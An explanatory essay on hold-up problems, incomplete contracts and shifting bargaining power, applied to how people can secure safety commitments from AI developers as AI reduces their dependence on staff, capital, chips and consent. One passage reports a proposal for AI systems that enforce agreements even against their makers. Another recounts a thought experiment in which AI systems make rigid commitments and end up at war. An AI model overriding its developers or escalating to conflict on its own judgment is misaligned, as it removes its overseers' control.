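# Hold-up problems and securing safety commitments from AI developers while they still depend on people

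## The hold-up problem and why contracts do not always solve it

In economics, a hold-up problem arises when one party has made an investment that is worth little outside its relationship with a particular partner, and the partner can then demand better terms. An investor who expects this invests too little or stays away, and both sides lose a project that would have been profitable. The word "hold-up" first meant the robbery of train and coach travellers. According to *The holdup game* (Brooks, 2020), the economist John Commons used it in 1924 for hard bargaining that was close to immoral but still legal, and Victor Goldberg gave it its modern sense in 1976.

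Most of the standard examples of hold-up come from car making, coal and electricity, but the same reasoning applies to AI developers. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have made promises about safety and sharing power to people outside their management, at a time when they needed engineers, investors, chip suppliers and permits. The people they need have leverage because they can harm the developer by withholding cooperation. If developers come to need them less, something else has to give developers a reason to keep their promises. A written contract is the obvious candidate, and economists have spent some fifty years working out when contracts fail to do this.

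### Sunk investments and gaps in contracts

A relationship-specific investment is spending or effort that loses most of its value if the relationship ends. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, give the example of a company that builds a power station next to a coal mine to burn the mine's coal. Before construction, the company could choose among several mines. Afterwards, it has one practical supplier, and the mine has one natural customer. Oliver Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation". Engel and Helland explain in *Does the Fundamental Transformation Deter Trade?* that competition protects buyer and seller until they strike the deal, after which each faces a monopolist.

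The company could sign a contract with the mine before it builds. But suppose the boiler works badly with impure coal, and there are too many possible impurities to write a rule for each beforehand. The company discovers only after the station is running that ash is the one that matters. This is an incomplete contract, which does not settle what happens in every circumstance, so somebody has to decide which part of the mine to dig.

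A residual control right is the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open. Grossman and Hart treat it as belonging to the asset's owner. In their simplest illustration, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies of a book from a printer. A second run turns out to be profitable, but the contract does not cover one. The owner of the printing press can decide whether to print it, and can charge for agreeing.

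### A project worth 100

Suppose a supplier can build a machine that only one buyer can use. The machine costs 60 to build and the finished project is worth 100, so going ahead yields a net gain of 40. The two have not agreed on a price.

Once the supplier has spent the 60, it cannot get the money back, so the two sides bargain over the full 100. Each side's disagreement payoff, the amount it gets if there is no deal, is zero, because the supplier has a machine that nobody else wants and the buyer has no machine. If they split the 100 equally, the supplier receives 50 and ends up with a loss of 10. A supplier that foresees this loss does not build, and nobody earns the net gain of 40. The buyer also loses out, since it would have gained 50 without investing anything.

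The equal split is an assumption, but under any split the supplier should build only if it expects to get at least 60 of the 100. A resale market would help. If the supplier could sell the machine elsewhere for 30, it would get that 30 plus half of the remaining 70, or 65 in total, and it would build. With equal splitting, the supplier would break even at a resale value of 20, a third of the outlay.

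Suppose instead that the two sign a binding contract at a price of 80 before the supplier spends anything. The supplier spends 60 and collects 80, and the buyer pays 80 for a machine worth 100, so each gains 20. The machine would get built at any price between 60 and 100. The buyer may still ask for a discount once it is built, but the supplier can refuse, deliver, and sue for the 80. The contract solves the hold-up problem by raising the supplier's disagreement payoff from zero to 80. This works only if a court can tell whether the supplier delivered what the buyer ordered, which usually requires that the two could describe the machine before it was built.

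In practice investment is a matter of degree, and Grossman and Hart model it that way. Two managers each choose how much to invest, and later they bargain over the decisions that the contract left open, splitting the gains from a deal 50:50. Each manager then invests up to the point where

½ × (marginal benefit if talks fail) + ½ × (marginal benefit under the deal) = 0,

with benefits counted net of the cost of investing. For efficient investment the second term would have to carry all the weight. In the model the talks never do fail, because both managers have the same information and bargaining costs nothing. The outcome they avoid still distorts what they invest, because it sets the terms on which they settle.

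### Ownership as a remedy

If hold-up arises from what happens when negotiations fail, one solution is to change who controls the assets at that point. A power company that owns the mine can order the miners to dig where the coal is low in ash. If the mining company owns the power station instead, it can have the boiler altered to burn the ashy coal. In either case, the owner has less to fear from failed negotiations and more reason to invest.

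Grossman and Hart questioned the earlier view that a firm can end haggling with its supplier by buying it, since the supplier's self-interested owner merely becomes a self-interested employee. They argue that a merger moves residual control rights from one party to another, and the party that loses them then has a weaker incentive to invest. The new owner cannot fix this by promising to interfere only when interference is useful, because these rights cover exactly the powers that nobody managed to write into the contract.

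The best arrangement depends on which firm's work suffers most when it lacks control. When each firm's results depend mainly on its own decisions, the two should stay separate. When the decisions the contract leaves open hardly affect the supplier, the buyer should own both firms, and the supplier should own both when those decisions hardly affect the buyer. If the contract could fix those decisions, ownership would not matter in this model, because investment would be efficient under any owner even though no contract can specify the investment itself. This suggests that a vote or a veto can protect someone relying on a promise in events that its wording misses, though it disadvantages whoever gives up the control.

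### Option contracts

A lighter remedy, the option contract, does not change ownership. In a well-known model by Oliver Hart and John Moore, when a trade falls through, a court cannot tell whether the seller refused to deliver or the buyer refused to accept. Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995), in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation*, modify this model by assuming that the court can verify delivery. The contract then gives the seller the right to decide whether to deliver, and sets one payment for delivery and another for non-delivery. This is enough for efficient investment and trade, with no special rules for renegotiation. In the machine example, the payments could be 80 on delivery and nothing otherwise. The buyer gains nothing by stalling, because the seller can hand the machine over and claim the money.

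The remedy can fail when the investment mainly benefits the other side. Suppose the 60 would go into quality, and the product is worth 100 to the buyer with that investment but nothing without it. A court can see that a product arrived but not how good it is. A seller with the right to deliver for 80 will deliver the worthless version. Giving the buyer the option to purchase at 80 does no better in theory. The buyer lets the option lapse and renegotiates, gaining 50 instead of the 20 from exercising the option. Expecting only 50 again, the seller does not invest the 60.

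Hoppe and Schmitz (2011), in *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*, tested this unfavourable case in a laboratory experiment with 960 participants. Standard theory predicts that a contract is useless in this case if the parties are free to renegotiate, but option contracts still raised investment incentives significantly compared with having no contract. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that Hart and Moore's (2008) idea of contracts as reference points may explain the result. On this view, people judge what they are owed by the terms they signed, so a seller would feel cheated if the buyer dropped an 80 option in order to offer 50, and might turn the offer down. This is some evidence that written promises affect behaviour beyond what can be enforced. However, we cannot tell from a laboratory experiment how much of that feeling would survive in a boardroom, where billions are at stake and different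 people make the decisions.

### Events that nobody can describe in advance

The remedies so far require that someone can describe what was promised, or at least recognise when it has been delivered. Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that being unable to describe future events matters much less than economists had assumed. Parties who cannot describe a future product may still be able to say what it could be worth to each of them, and with what probability. They can write the contract in terms of those payoffs and fill in the physical details later.

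The difficulty is honesty. Buyer and seller will both know the true value by then, but the court will not, and the buyer has every reason to understate it. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, sets out a procedure that the two could sign at the start:

1. The buyer announces what the product is worth to it, and the seller announces what it costs to make.
2. The seller may challenge the buyer's figure. A challenged buyer pays the seller a fine and then chooses between two offers, which the seller has designed so that an honest buyer would take the first and a lying buyer the second.
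3. If the buyer takes the second offer, the lie is out and the trade goes through on those terms. If the buyer takes the first, the challenge has failed, and the seller pays a penalty of twice the fine.
4. The buyer may challenge the seller's figure in the same way. If nobody challenges, they trade at a price computed from the two announcements, which gives each side the full return on its own investment.

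Suppose a buyer values a product at 100 but claims it is worth 70. The seller challenges the claim and offers a choice between no product with no payment and the product for 85. A buyer who really valued it at 70 would decline, since buying would lose 15. This buyer would gain 15, so he buys it, which exposes the lie. A buyer who anticipates this announces 100 in the first place.

Hart and Moore, in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), and Ilya Segal, in a paper of the same year, object that the parties cannot bind themselves not to renegotiate. Maskin illustrates the objection with the penalty for a failed challenge. If the penalty goes to the buyer, a buyer who has lied will deliberately pick the first offer to make the honest challenge fail and collect the money. The penalty therefore has to go to an outsider. But just before it is paid, the buyer and seller would both be better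 off cancelling that clause and sharing the money, which would let the lying buyer profit after all. In the models of Segal and of Hart and Moore, where the number of possible futures is vast, such procedures achieve nothing that the parties could not have had with no contract.

Maskin has two replies. First, he and Tirole doubt that determined parties are unable to rule out renegotiation. Second, even if they are unable, the penalty can be a lottery, provided the parties are risk-averse. The seller has an equal chance of paying the buyer a large sum or receiving the same sum from the buyer. A risk-averse seller will want to avoid this gamble, while the buyer, who gains nothing from it on average, has no motive to bring it about.

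Both sides reason soundly but disagree about the premises. Maskin grants that his procedure does not resemble the contracts people use, and that people may not be able to forecast their payoffs as well as it requires. The second concession matters more for promises about a new technology. People who disagree about whether a future AI system would be a useful product or a catastrophe have no common list of payoffs to write into a contract, so the theorem is of little help to them.

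### General Motors and Fisher Body

Economists usually illustrate hold-up with the relationship between General Motors and Fisher Body, a Detroit maker of car bodies. In 1919 General Motors bought 60 per cent of Fisher Body and signed a ten-year contract to buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher at cost plus 17.6 per cent. The exclusivity protected Fisher, which had to invest in equipment for General Motors' cars. The price formula protected General Motors, as did a rule that it would pay no more than other customers did for similar products. A voting trust kept the Fisher brothers in effective control for five years despite General Motors' majority stake. In 1926 General Motors acquired the remaining 40 per cent.

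Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian made the case famous in a 1978 article, which Klein elaborated over the next twenty years. In their telling, demand for closed cars jumped and Fisher exploited the formula. It used labour-heavy methods because it earned another 17.6 cents on every dollar of wages. It also kept its plants away from General Motors' assembly lines so that it could earn the same margin on transport costs. General Motors found this intolerable and bought the company.

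In *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, Ronald Coase (2000), whose 1937 essay founded the economic theory of the firm, concludes that no hold-up took place. The new body plants of 1922 and 1923 stood close to General Motors plants, in Pontiac, St. Louis, Flint, Lansing and elsewhere. He found no evidence that Fisher used wasteful methods, which would in any case have hurt its sales to other carmakers. Fred Fisher had been on General Motors' executive committee since 1922 and his brother Lawrence took over Cadillac in 1925, which would be odd if the brothers were exploiting the company. In *The Fable of Fisher Body*, Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000) independently reviewed the history and also found a relationship based on trust rather than the opportunism described in textbooks.

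Klein (2000), in *Fisher—General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, conceded part of the earlier account but still concluded that Fisher had held up General Motors. He found that 12 of the 14 assembly plants Fisher built or bought between 1919 and 1924 were near General Motors facilities, and that the contract worked well in those years. He now placed the hold-up in 1925 and 1926, when Fisher declined to build a large plant in Flint. Coase considered this a normal business dispute, since Fisher served its other customers from Detroit and wanted to expand there. Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, accepts that Fisher built the early plants next to General Motors, but distinguishes a threat to refuse from the concessions the threat extracts.

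Fisher is supposed to have extracted money for construction from General Motors. According to Brooks, the firms built six plants beside Chevrolet factories between 1922 and 1924, and General Motors paid for three. The 1919 contract had no express term on where new plants should go or who should finance them. Klein treats the expense as Fisher's obligation, which makes General Motors' contribution look like a hold-up payment. Brooks sees no basis for that obligation, and notes that General Motors could order bodies elsewhere if Fisher failed to meet its requirements. Brooks was Coase's research assistant and mostly takes his side, but the text of the contract supports Brooks on this point.

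The case therefore clearly shows an incomplete contract, but only someone who already believes that Fisher was obliged to provide the plants would see it as a hold-up. When a promise leaves a matter open, an outsider can seldom tell opportunism from a fair request for compensation, and the parties themselves may honestly disagree about which it is.

Coase thought that long-term contracts, and each firm's concern for its future business, usually keep opportunism in check. Businessmen told him in 1932 that a customer could also protect itself by buying the specialised equipment, even when it sat in the supplier's plant. A. O. Smith, a Milwaukee firm, used highly specialised machinery to make car frames, chiefly for General Motors, and the two companies worked together for decades without merging. Klein's theory is closer to Coase's view than their quarrel suggests. He holds that contract terms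 and reputation together create a "self-enforcing range", within which both sides prefer to keep to their understanding, and that hold-ups occur when conditions move outside it.

### When one side grows stronger

A relationship can also fall outside Klein's range because one party comes to need the other less, regardless of any sunk investment in machinery. Political scientists have studied this problem between states, which cannot rely on courts to enforce their agreements. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asks why states fight when war is costly and a settlement could spare them both that cost. One of his answers is a commitment problem, in which both sides would accept a deal but it fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), shows that the same mechanism lies behind several kinds of conflict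 that scholars had explained separately.

In a made-up example, two states share revenue of 100 a year for two years. Either can start a war, which costs each side 10 and gives the winner all the revenue from then on. The declining state would win with probability 0.8 this year and 0.2 next year. Fighting now is worth 150 to the declining state (0.8 × 200, less 10) and 30 to the rising state. Peace saves 20, so both could do better with a deal that gives the declining state all of this year's 100 and 60 of next year's, leaving 40 for the rising state.

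Next year, though, the rising state could fight and expect 70 (0.8 × 100, less 10), so it will not settle for 40. The declining state can therefore count on at most 30 next year, or 130 in all, against the 150 it gets from attacking now. So it attacks, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. The rising state may be sincere when it promises the 60, but its rival has to consider what it will want to do next year, when it is stronger.

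These figures illustrate Powell's general condition that bargaining breaks down when power shifts so far and so fast that the rising side's disagreement payoff grows by more than the amount that agreement saves. Here that payoff grows by 40, from 30 to 70, and peace saves 20. If the declining state's chances fell only to 0.6, the rising state could expect 30 from a war next year, no more than it could get from one now, and a peaceful division would hold.

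Hold-up has the same structure, with a sunk investment changing what each side would get if they failed to agree. In AI, the technology itself may cause the shift. As a developer's systems take over more of its engineers' work, the developer gains bargaining power over those engineers, and it cannot credibly promise not to use the power it will have later. The engineers' equivalent of an early war is to refuse to work while refusing still hurts the developer, or to demand something now that the developer cannot take back afterwards. How long they can wait depends on how quickly the developer's need for them falls.

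## What AI developers still need from people, and how that could change

AI developers depend on other people for staff, capital, chips, electricity and building permits, customers, legal permission and public consent. Anyone who supplies one of these can withhold it, but most suppliers could lose some of their bargaining power as AI improves or the developer grows richer.

| What the developer needs | Who can withhold it | What would weaken their hold |
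|---|---|---|
| Staff | Researchers and engineers, above all the scarcest ones | AI that does their work |
| Capital | Investors and lenders | Profits, and money they have already handed over |
| Chips | Chip companies, and governments that control exports | Rival suppliers, the developer's own designs, a large existing stock |
| Electricity and permits | Utilities, local authorities, residents | Private power plants, competition between locations |
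| Customers | Businesses, consumers, government agencies | A customer base too scattered to act together |
| Legal permission | Legislatures, regulators, courts | Lobbying, and a state that relies on the company |
| Public consent | Voters, workers, users | Daily reliance on AI, and job losses that make strikes harmless |

People's leverage over a developer also depends on when they contribute. Staff and customers contribute every day and can stop at any time. An investor who has already paid, or a council that has issued a permanent permit, has little left to withhold.

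### Staff

Top researchers have unusually strong leverage over their employers. They are so scarce that competition for them pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes several cases where they seem to have changed company policy. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI also backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, late in the process, an auditing bill in California. Employees say they helped bring about this friendlier attitude to regulation. Staff pressure may explain only part of the change, though, because an OpenAI spokesperson attributed the company's positions to what it sees in its own technology, and people close to the companies told Curi that executives were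 also reacting to a political backlash.

Employees have also acted together. More than 1,000 backed a petition on "pacing the frontier". When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns. But employers can push back. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information.

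AI could weaken this hold by doing the researchers' work. In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how far this had gone, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The main figure, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, was that the company's model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives more detail. The 26% is for August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

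Anthropic based these numbers on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded how automated each task was. Because Anthropic used its own product to grade that product, its estimate of the level of automation could easily be wrong. But a constant grading error would not produce such a steep rise in six months.

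The evaluation organisation METR (2026), in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, also found that AI was speeding up the company's work. According to a summary by Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Most of this came from AI assisting researchers, since AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders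 depend on the developer to tell them how long their leverage will last.

The share of tasks that AI leads is a poor guide to people's bargaining power. Suppose AI took over 26 of every 100 hours of work and finished them instantly. People would still have to do the other 74, so the project could go at most 1.35 times as fast, and it would stop if they walked out. This calculation leaves out the help that AI gives with tasks that people lead. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how fast the whole can go. At Anthropic, the slow part is now human review of code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

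Code reviewers may therefore gain leverage while programmers lose it. What an AI developer could achieve without staff may stay low until AI can do nearly everything, and then rise steeply. In Powell's analysis, fast shifts in power like this make bargaining break down. The Decoder reports that Anthropic also describes a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. Each of the 100 would be hard to replace, but a company could pick 100 people for their loyalty, or make them all rich, much more easily than it could 10,000.

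### Investors and customers

Investors can best set terms before they invest, because the company keeps the money even if they later sell their shares. Anthropic's prospectus for a public share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes a voting structure that gives investors little formal control. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can generally elect a majority of the board. Employees receive shares that vote only on certain limited matters, and strategic business partners mostly hold shares with no vote.

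This structure makes it harder for investors to demand safety, but also harder for them to demand that the company give it up for profit. Investors' remaining leverage comes from the company's need for more money, which rising sales could reduce. According to a Financial Times story that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic's annualised revenue was $65 billion in July 2026, up from $47 billion in May.

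The same story mentions 6,000 customers that each spend at least $100,000 a year. They could do the company great harm by leaving together, but 6,000 businesses would be hard to organise, and most could do little harm alone.

A developer could also choose to sell less. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe a debate inside the two companies. Both have models far more powerful than those they sell, and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some people want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, while others want to stop training new ones. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

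If a developer kept its models internal, customers could not misuse them, but outsiders would also have less leverage over the developer. Customers could not refuse to buy access, and independent researchers could not test the models. The developer could still sell products that rely on the models, for example in science or business. Customers would then keep some financial leverage but know much less about what the developer was doing.

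### Chips, electricity and permits

Only a few companies can supply advanced chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. Each company can refuse orders, and governments can ban exports. This leverage mostly affects how fast a developer can grow, because the chips already in its data centres keep working. Developers can reduce their dependence by buying from several suppliers or by designing their own chips, as Google does.

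Electricity is a daily need, though a developer with its own power plant can do without the local utility. Residents and local authorities have more influence over new sites. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, describes a backlash in both American parties against data-centre construction, and growing protests in Britain, in *Workers actually have significant leverage on AI right now* (2026). A permit gives most leverage before construction, but the finished building is a sunk asset that remains within a government's reach because its owner cannot move it. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says shortages of energy and chips could stall AI progress, but considers a stall unlikely because it has not seen progress flatten so far.

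### Legal permission and public consent

Governments can withhold permission and purchases, but they do not always use this power to obtain more safety. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let its models be used for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with the company in August, a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The government was using its leverage against a limit the company had set for itself. Anthropic's researchers pressed the company the other way, which,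 according to Curi, complicated its efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

The public can withhold consent through elections, protests and boycotts. Herbst (2026), in *The Clause That Can't Fire*, relays an Axios report that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately planning for a public revolt after an AI catastrophe. They expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet or even water. They believe no regulation can pass now, but they want to shape the rules that leaders would turn to afterwards. OpenAI said its exercises cover a range of scenarios and treat none as inevitable. If the executives are right, public leverage would peak suddenly, when people are angry and have had little time to decide what to ask for.

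People who lose their jobs to AI can no longer threaten to strike. In an essay for American Compass, Marty Manley, a former union organiser, quotes the chief executive of a leading AI company, who warned that ordinary people would lose their economic leverage and that power would become severely concentrated. Manley thinks the warning may be right, but he recommends scepticism because experts have often overstated how many jobs a new technology would destroy.

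### A promise at two dates

Suppose a developer and the people it needs can run a project worth 100, both now and later. If they fail to agree, the people get nothing and the developer gets what it can make alone. As in the machine example, they split the gain from cooperation equally.

| | Now | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Value with cooperation | 100 | 100 |
| Value to the developer alone | 20 | 90 |
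| Gain from cooperation | 80 | 10 |
| People's half of the gain | 40 | 5 |
| Developer's total | 60 | 95 |

The people can obtain 40 now but only 5 later. If they foresee this, they may ask the developer to promise them 20 at the later date. When that date comes, the developer has 80 if it keeps the promise and 95 if it breaks the promise and bargains afresh. Breaking it gains 15. (The developer could also refuse to deal with them at all, but it would then have only 90.)

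Breach cost is everything that a party loses by breaking its promise, including penalties, lost cooperation and reputation. The promise of 20 survives only if the developer's breach cost is at least 15. For other numbers, the condition is

breach cost ≥ promised amount − ½ × (100 − value to the developer alone).

If the developer could make only 60 alone, the people could bargain for 20 anyway, so the promise would need no enforcement. If it could make the full 100 alone, breaking the promise would have to cost it 20.

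The people may also have given something up for the promise. Suppose they accept 25 now instead of 40 in return for 20 later instead of 5. They get 45 either way. But if the developer can break the promise without penalty, it can pay them only 5 later, leaving them with 30. This is a hold-up, with their earlier concession as the sunk investment. If people expect this, they will insist on 40 now, when the developer may be short of money. A developer that wants cheaper cooperation today therefore has a selfish reason to make its promises hard to break.

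### Making a breach expensive

The most familiar way to raise the breach cost is a legal penalty. The developer has to discount a fine by the chance of avoiding it, so a fine of 30 with a 50% chance of enforcement only just matches a gain of 15 from a breach. Growth can make a fixed fine too small. If the developer promised a fifth of the project, and both the project and what the developer could make alone turn out ten times as large, the gain from a breach rises from 15 to 150. Damages for harm are also limited by what the company can pay. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what any single insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, can cover.

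A developer can deposit money or shares with a third party and forfeit them if it breaks a safety commitment. Nobody then has to collect a penalty from a company that has become much stronger. The developer can also give people a vote or a veto, so that it cannot lawfully change course without them.

Reputation is a less dependable deterrent than a deposit or a court penalty. A developer that breaks its word to one group may lose recruits, customers and investors from others, but those losses hurt it only while it still needs these people. If AI replaces the recruits and revenue replaces the investors, losing them does less harm just as a breach becomes more tempting. A deposit or court penalty does not automatically weaken in this way, though a very powerful company might gain influence over the court.

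People can also remain necessary through backloading, which means spreading investment or payment so that much of it comes late and each side still has something to lose. A chip supplier could deliver in instalments, and a government could issue permits that expire. In the two-date example, this would lower what the developer could make alone at the later date. If that amount fell from 90 to 60, a promise of 20 would hold without any penalty. But a supplier that insists on instalments may lose the order to one that does not.

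### The case for agreeing early

In the two-date example, both sides know who will be stronger later. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, considers agreements made without that knowledge before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly accelerates its own improvement. In its main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage over the other. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, but they could instead agree to take 5,000 each.

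Forethought assumes that each side has logarithmic utility, so every tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to it. In base-10 logarithms, 10,000 units have a utility of 4 and 1 unit has a utility of 0. An even gamble between the two has an average utility of 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Sharing the 10,000 units equally gives each side 5,000, fifty times that guaranteed amount.

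Because each side would accept anything above 100, the agreement leaves 9,800 units to bargain over. If one side's chance of winning is p, this surplus is

10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1−p)).

It falls to 6,016 when one side has a 90% chance of winning, and to 879 at 99%. The stronger side would accept an even split only if its chance of winning were no higher than about 92%.

Waiting could also increase the surplus, if the odds move back towards even. But if both sides already use all the information they have, they cannot expect the odds to move in one direction on average. A move away from even odds reduces the surplus more than an equal move towards them increases it, so the expected surplus shrinks with time. The weaker side has the most reason to hurry, and it can offer the stronger side a larger share to compensate it for not holding out.

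Forethought suggests the same reasoning could apply to companies. A developer that does not know whether it or a rival will lead might accept limits that would protect it if it lost. Once it is confident of winning, it has much less reason to agree.

The size of the benefit depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic utility. A party that valued every unit equally would rate the gamble at 5,000.5 units, slightly more than the 5,000 from sharing, and would gain nothing from the deal. A founder or a government with unlimited ambitions might value units this way.

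Enforcement is harder, because a state confident of taking nearly everything has little to fear from sanctions or a bad reputation. Forethought proposes that both sides could grow in step, with enough monitoring that neither could win by a single breach. They could also build AI systems that enforce the terms even against their makers, or create a joint military force to enforce them. Or they could agree for a limited period and then renegotiate, much as the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years. But whoever is stronger at the renegotiation will get better terms, as in the two-date example, so both sides may race to be stronger by then.

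Forethought is unsure whether such deals could hold but more hopeful than not. A reader of its shorter version, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, replied that powerful parties have often broken their agreements throughout history. That objection will be hard to answer until someone tests the proposed mechanisms. Companies and individuals can at least go to court, but Forethought notes that in most common-law countries people generally cannot sign away income from a contract that does not yet exist. A court might therefore not enforce a promised share of future AI wealth.

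### The case for waiting

Forethought also gives several reasons for delay, including that people may not understand what they are agreeing to. Someone who sells a claim to future resources may later realise that their reasoning was poor even given what anyone knew at the time. Insuring a house that never burns down is not a mistake in this sense. If AI has also made the seller's labour less valuable, they may be unable to earn back the loss.

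Early terms can also be unfair. In the 1990s the Russian government gave all citizens equal vouchers for a share of national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums. A small number of insiders, who understood far better what the vouchers were worth, became extremely rich.

The advantage of moving first can produce bad agreements. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that care only about the consequences of their actions. If two such agents play chicken, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. Each therefore wants to commit first, before learning very much. If both throw out their wheels at once, they crash. In another example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies but have slightly different ideas of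 what counts as bullying, and they end up at war. Kokotajlo is not certain that this is a big problem. A developer and its staff could end up in a milder version if each announced demands it could not withdraw.

Forethought proposes safeguards, such as testing whether people understand a deal and capping what they can stake, perhaps at 10% of their eventual claim. It also suggests letting a future AI model cancel a deal that was badly conceived from the start. However, if the stronger side had trained the model or could influence it, that side could use this provision to get out of a good deal.

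These objections apply most strongly to permanent divisions of wealth or power. A promise to admit outside inspectors for five years requires much less foresight, and the parties can let it lapse if it proves useless.

### Whether the leverage will last

Waiting does less harm if people keep their leverage. The TUC argues that workers are in a strong position because businesses have been slow to take up AI. Only one in six British firms is adopting it, and employers need their workers' knowledge to make it useful. Ford recently rehired veteran engineers after its AI systems failed. Politicians also have reason to listen, since seven in ten people in Britain are worried about AI's economic effects.

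The TUC calls the current period a "window of leverage" and urges workers to use it to win legal rights and a share of the gains. *Strike while AI is hot*, from the British think tank IPPR, also recommends rebuilding worker power now, through duties on employers to disclose and consult about AI, new bargaining rights and seats for workers on company boards. But unions start from a weak position in the United States, where Manley notes in American Compass that they represent fewer than 6% of private-sector workers. He describes Hollywood writers and actors, who restricted how studios could use AI, as exceptions. Most of this leverage is over employers that use AI, so it affects developers only through their sales.

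Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a stronger reason to expect human influence to last in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organisational change will determine how quickly it affects society. AI might speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. Regulation, professional norms and political opposition can also slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the use of AI in safety-critical fields lags decades behind its invention. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended work. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced.

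If they are right, regulators, hospitals and other large institutions will keep some hold over developers for a long time. The developers' own staff can be less sure of keeping theirs. An AI company can adopt its own tools without waiting for a clinical trial or a licence, and Anthropic's figures suggest that it has done so quickly. AI companies will need their researchers for as long as AI remains bad at open-ended research, but that could change much sooner than hospitals do. Researchers may therefore do best to use their influence now to obtain promises that a government or court can still enforce when the company no longer needs its researchers.

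## Oil and mining contracts after the investment is sunk

Oil companies that invest abroad can face hold-up by the government that invited them. They have to spend heavily before they sell any oil, and they cannot take the wells home if the government later changes the terms. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon called the usual course of events the obsolescing bargain:

1. A government has oil or ore but lacks the money and skill to extract it. Companies can choose among several countries, so the government offers low taxes and other good terms.
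2. The company pays for the wells, pipelines or mine.
3. Bargaining power passes to the government, because the company's assets have become hostages, as Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) put it in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*.
4. The government raises taxes, demands a share of the ownership or seizes the project.

In 2006 Russia made Shell cut its share of the Sakhalin-II gas project from 55% to 27.5%. Shell reputedly sold the stake for far less than its market value (Stroebel and van Benthem, 2013, *Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation*). Officials cited environmental concerns, but most observers saw a textbook hold-up, according to *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights* (Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez). Rich democracies also change the terms. Britain raised its basic North Sea tax rate from 45% in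 1978 to 75% in 1982 (Thomas and Worrall, 1990, *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*).

Outright seizure is less common than Vernon's sequence might suggest. According to a count cited by Thomas and Worrall, governments in 76 developing countries forced foreign owners to give up at least 1,535 firms between 1960 and 1976. These firms made up only 4.4% of the book value of foreign-owned business in those countries. Most governments left most foreign companies in place, even though no court could have stopped a seizure.

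### How late payments protect early investments

Thomas and Worrall explain this restraint with a self-enforcing agreement, which each side keeps because it gains more from continuing to cooperate than from breaking the agreement. A government that seizes a project gets this year's revenue but loses the taxes the company would have paid later. The company can make seizure less attractive by backloading, which means starting small, investing more each year and promising to pay most of the taxes later.

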